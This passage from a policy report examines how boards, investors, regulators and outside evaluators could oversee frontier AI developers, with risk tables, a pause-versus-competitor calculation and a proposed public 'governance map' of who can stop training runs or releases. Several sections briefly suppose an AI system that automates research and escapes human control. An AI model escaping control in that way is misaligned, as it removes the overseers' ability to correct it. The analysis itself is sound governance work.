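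Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor who first applied amoral drift to AI companies, still sees a role for boards. According to a review in Jotwell, he thinks combining profit with safety is more promising than suppressing greed. He recommends directors with different viewpoints and "greater cognitive distance", and boardroom norms that reward time and robust discussion. But he thinks corporate governance is ultimately ineffective against existential risk. *Avoiding AI catastrophe is 'beyond corporate governance'* (Hinks, 2023) reports that he considers public governance of these risks inevitable, with boards helping during the transition.

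### Investors who own a little of everything

Some investors have a financial reason to want cautious directors. Gordon (2022) notes in *Systematic Stewardship* that large index funds spread their money across the whole market, which protects them if one company fails but not if a shock hits every company at once. The funds should therefore accept a lower profit at one company if this sufficiently reduces the danger to all the others, and their managers should support measures that reduce that danger.

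Gordon names climate change, financial instability and social instability as risks, but not AI. A commentary in Nepal News extends the argument to AI and proposes a global compact on existential risk among major asset owners.

The hypothetical release from the beginning of the report illustrates the extent of the argument. It would add $100 billion to the value of a company worth $1.1 trillion, with some chance of killing everyone. The table shows the probability of everyone dying at which each party's expected loss would equal the gain, assuming that all companies together are worth $100 trillion and each life is worth $10 million.

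| Whose losses count | What a catastrophe would destroy | Highest acceptable chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An investor who owns only this company | $1.2 trillion, including the gain | About 1 in 12 |
| An investor who owns a share of every company | About $100 trillion | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Humanity | $80,000 trillion | About 1 in 800,000 |

A diversified investor is much more cautious than the company's other owners, but she would still accept a risk 800 times higher than humanity should accept. She would vote for the release at the 1 in 10,000 chance in the original example. The calculation leaves out her own life, any benefits to people who own no shares, and any part of the gain that comes at the expense of other companies she owns.

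There is also a legal difficulty. According to a seminar summary from Columbia SIPA, Columbia University's school of public affairs, protecting the whole system can impose short-term costs on individual companies, which current fiduciary rules do not allow. Gordon (2023) gives a partial answer, citing a case in which an oil company made its subsidiary pay large dividends and used the money for its own exploration, leaving the subsidiary short of cash. He asks why directors who may run a company to suit its controlling stockholder may not also accommodate fully diversified stockholders.

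Even if the law allowed it, diversified investors could not elect cautious directors at any frontier developer, because founders, the Trust or the Foundation control the elections. Investors could still publicly support a board that delays a model, which might reassure staff who worry about their shares.

### Nobody elected them

One argument against giving directors authority over AI development is that people whom an AI catastrophe could kill should have some say in whether a company may risk it. Directors get their positions from founders, trustees or one another, and the public cannot remove them, so on this view they have no right to decide for humanity. Fried and Reiter describe mission-bound directors as "answerable to nobody but themselves". Leo Strine, the former chief justice who wrote the Blue Bell opinion, stresses that outside regulation remains important and warns against letting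 corporations undermine it (Strine 2025).

The objection that directors are unelected applies equally to the chief executive, who will decide if they don't. It is a good reason to want a law, but it gives little reason to prefer managers to directors. It also applies less to stopping a project than to starting one. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that Rome's tribunes could forbid things but not run them. If directors delay a model by six weeks, an elected government can still encourage its release later, but perhaps no government could reverse their approval of a system that automates AI research and escapes human control.

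A veto can also hurt people. Patients might die waiting for a drug that the blocked model would have helped to discover. Directors who block a whole field of research for years are making public policy, and they would need a much stronger mandate for that than the one they have for a short delay.

### The less careful competitor

The argument from competition is that if a careful company holds back, a less careful one may take its customers and its technical lead. The most dangerous systems would then come from the company least able to control them, so directors who care about humanity should not make their company hold back alone. Fried and Reiter make this argument about commercial competition. They expect companies without such directors to "rush to seize profitable opportunities" that the others give up. Amodei makes a geopolitical version, and Rosenbacke and colleagues report his view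 that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how much democracies can slow down.

The strength of this argument depends on the size of the lead and the length of the pause. Suppose a careful company has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds a certain system first, and a competitor has a 4% chance. Six months of extra safety work would halve the careful company's risk to 1%. If there is a 30% chance that the competitor overtakes it during those months, the overall risk with a pause is 1.9%, slightly below the 2% risk without one. The pause reduces risk as long as the chance of being overtaken is below one in three. These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones, but a board can ask managers for their estimates before accepting that a delay is useless.

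Many safety measures also give competitors little advantage. A company that isolates its agents properly during training may lose only a few days. Christiano thinks developers can lay the groundwork for international coordination on their own, for example by working towards common safety standards.

### What founders know

Founders have usually spent years on the technology, while many directors have other full-time jobs. If the person who understands a risk best should decide what to do about it, the decision should go to the founder. Hart and Zingales also list shares with extra votes among the ways a founder could keep a company from abandoning its social aims.

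But people who understand a risk can still be under pressure to take it, as the chief executives' statements in September showed. Experts inside a company can also disagree with its course. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's stress tests of alignment, which look for flaws in how its models behave. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for solving alignment in AI far more capable than people, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Directors can hear from both Hubinger and Amodei before they vote.

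The founders' knowledge matters most in decisions about research priorities. A director can more easily judge whether a test was thorough than whether an unproven idea will work in three years. She could refuse to fund automating AI research until certain safeguards exist, but let researchers choose among the remaining methods.

### Whether a board delays regulation

A respected board may persuade legislators, who have limited time, that somebody is already dealing with the problem. Giving directors more authority could therefore postpone laws that would bind every company. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect their own proposal to give markets the same false reassurance.

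California and New York passed their frontier AI laws even though OpenAI and Anthropic already had unusual boards, so these boards do not prevent regulation altogether, though the laws might have been stronger without them. Private supervision can also prepare the way for legislation. Before a central bank existed, for example, American banks supervised one another. New York's clearing house inspected members that were the subject of rumours and could expel any that failed the inspection. Statutory supervision later replaced this arrangement.

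### Authority over each decision

| Decision | Main reason to involve directors | Main difficulty | Authority the arguments support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release | The evidence is in one place, and a delay is reversible | Managers select the evidence | A veto, and the right to order more tests |
| Training | A model can do harm before its release | Warnings are scattered, and events move quickly | Safety rules set in advance, and the power to stop a run |
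| Research priorities | They shape the company's models years ahead | Directors know less than researchers and have no public mandate | Limits on dangerous goals, but no choice of methods |
| Overall pace | A board can reduce its company's contribution | It cannot slow anyone else | The power to join agreements and to set its own company's speed |

The case for giving directors authority is strongest for releases and for containment during training. Amoral drift weakens all four kinds of authority, but it should most weaken authority over decisions that threaten the value of staff's shares for a long time. Ending a major research programme might do that, but a two-week delay hardly does.

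### How other overseers compare

| Overseer | Information | Independence | Speed | Legitimacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board of directors | Can demand anything, but officers select most of it | Depends on who appoints and pays the directors | Days | Weak |
| Statutory regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Strong towards companies, weaker towards politicians | Weeks with existing powers, years for new ones | Strongest |
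| Embedded outside evaluators | Access like an employee's | Weak if the company pays them | Days to warn, with no power to stop | Limited, unless a public body appoints them |
| Private standard-setting bodies | What companies agree to show them | At risk if companies can choose a lenient one | Faster than legislation | Partly derived from government approval |
| Agreements between companies | What signatories share | Weak, because companies supervise themselves | Slow to negotiate, possibly quick to apply | Weak |

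A regulator is the only overseer discussed here with a public mandate, but Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a central regulator would adapt too slowly. He notes that some legal thresholds failed to capture the first reasoning models, which owed their abilities to extra training after the usual stage. He would regulate the company as a whole, including its internal processes and the models it never releases. This would cover many of the decisions a board oversees.

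Ball also proposes that governments license several competing private bodies to check whether developers meet a heightened standard of care. Joining one would be voluntary, and in return a developer would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Directors would get an outside opinion on safety, but they would lose one commercial reason to delay a model, since the company would pay less for some kinds of harm. The bodies might also relax their standards to attract members, and Ball includes safeguards against this.

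Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. Amodei compared the idea to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that the arrangement lacks three things that make bank supervision work: supervisors whose pay the bank does not control, a known sequence of increasingly serious interventions, and the power to act at the end of that sequence. That power is also not enough if supervisors don't use it. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

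Agreements between companies are the only private arrangement that could slow the overall pace of AI development. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the limits should take effect only after a set number of developers have signed, so that nobody has to go first. A company could still withdraw or move its work abroad if a limit became expensive. Ball warns that companies may break antitrust law even by sharing safety information, and recommends sharing it through an intermediary. An agreement to slow down would probably face greater antitrust problems, so it might need government approval.

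### Publishing who can stop what

The October 2026 paper *Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke and colleagues, asks companies to answer three questions in public:

1. Who inside the company can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
2. Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

Part of the answer would be a "governance map" showing who can stop what, who can override that person, and which body must be told about the override. The paper lists three actions that someone independent of the chief executive should be able to stop: starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability level, and letting agents operate outside a test environment.

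Companies would also publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They would set out in advance which checks must be complete before the next major step. If a company built a model in four months and reviewers needed six to check it, the board would know that the company might be starting its next model before anyone understood the current one, though the difference would not prove that the current model was dangerous.

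The paper proposes starting with the publication of a map, followed by contracts that give outsiders the power to stop certain actions, and eventually legislation. A company can publish a map without slowing down or revealing anything about its models. OpenAI would have to specify whether its Safety and Security Committee can stop a training run. According to Fried and Reiter's summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026), the committee can block any company action "relating to safety and security", which would seem to include training runs. Google DeepMind would have to name the "appropriate corporate governance bodies" in its safety framework.

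Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that hospitals and banks will prefer developers with good answers, because these customers have to defend their own use of AI. They offer no evidence that customers do this yet, and admit that the first company to publish gains nothing if customers don't ask. Three of the four also work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they may benefit if the idea spreads. A map could reveal whom to pressure, and a company could fill it with people who would never use their powers. Even so, directors, staff and regulators could use it to find out whom to contact when they thought a training run should stop.
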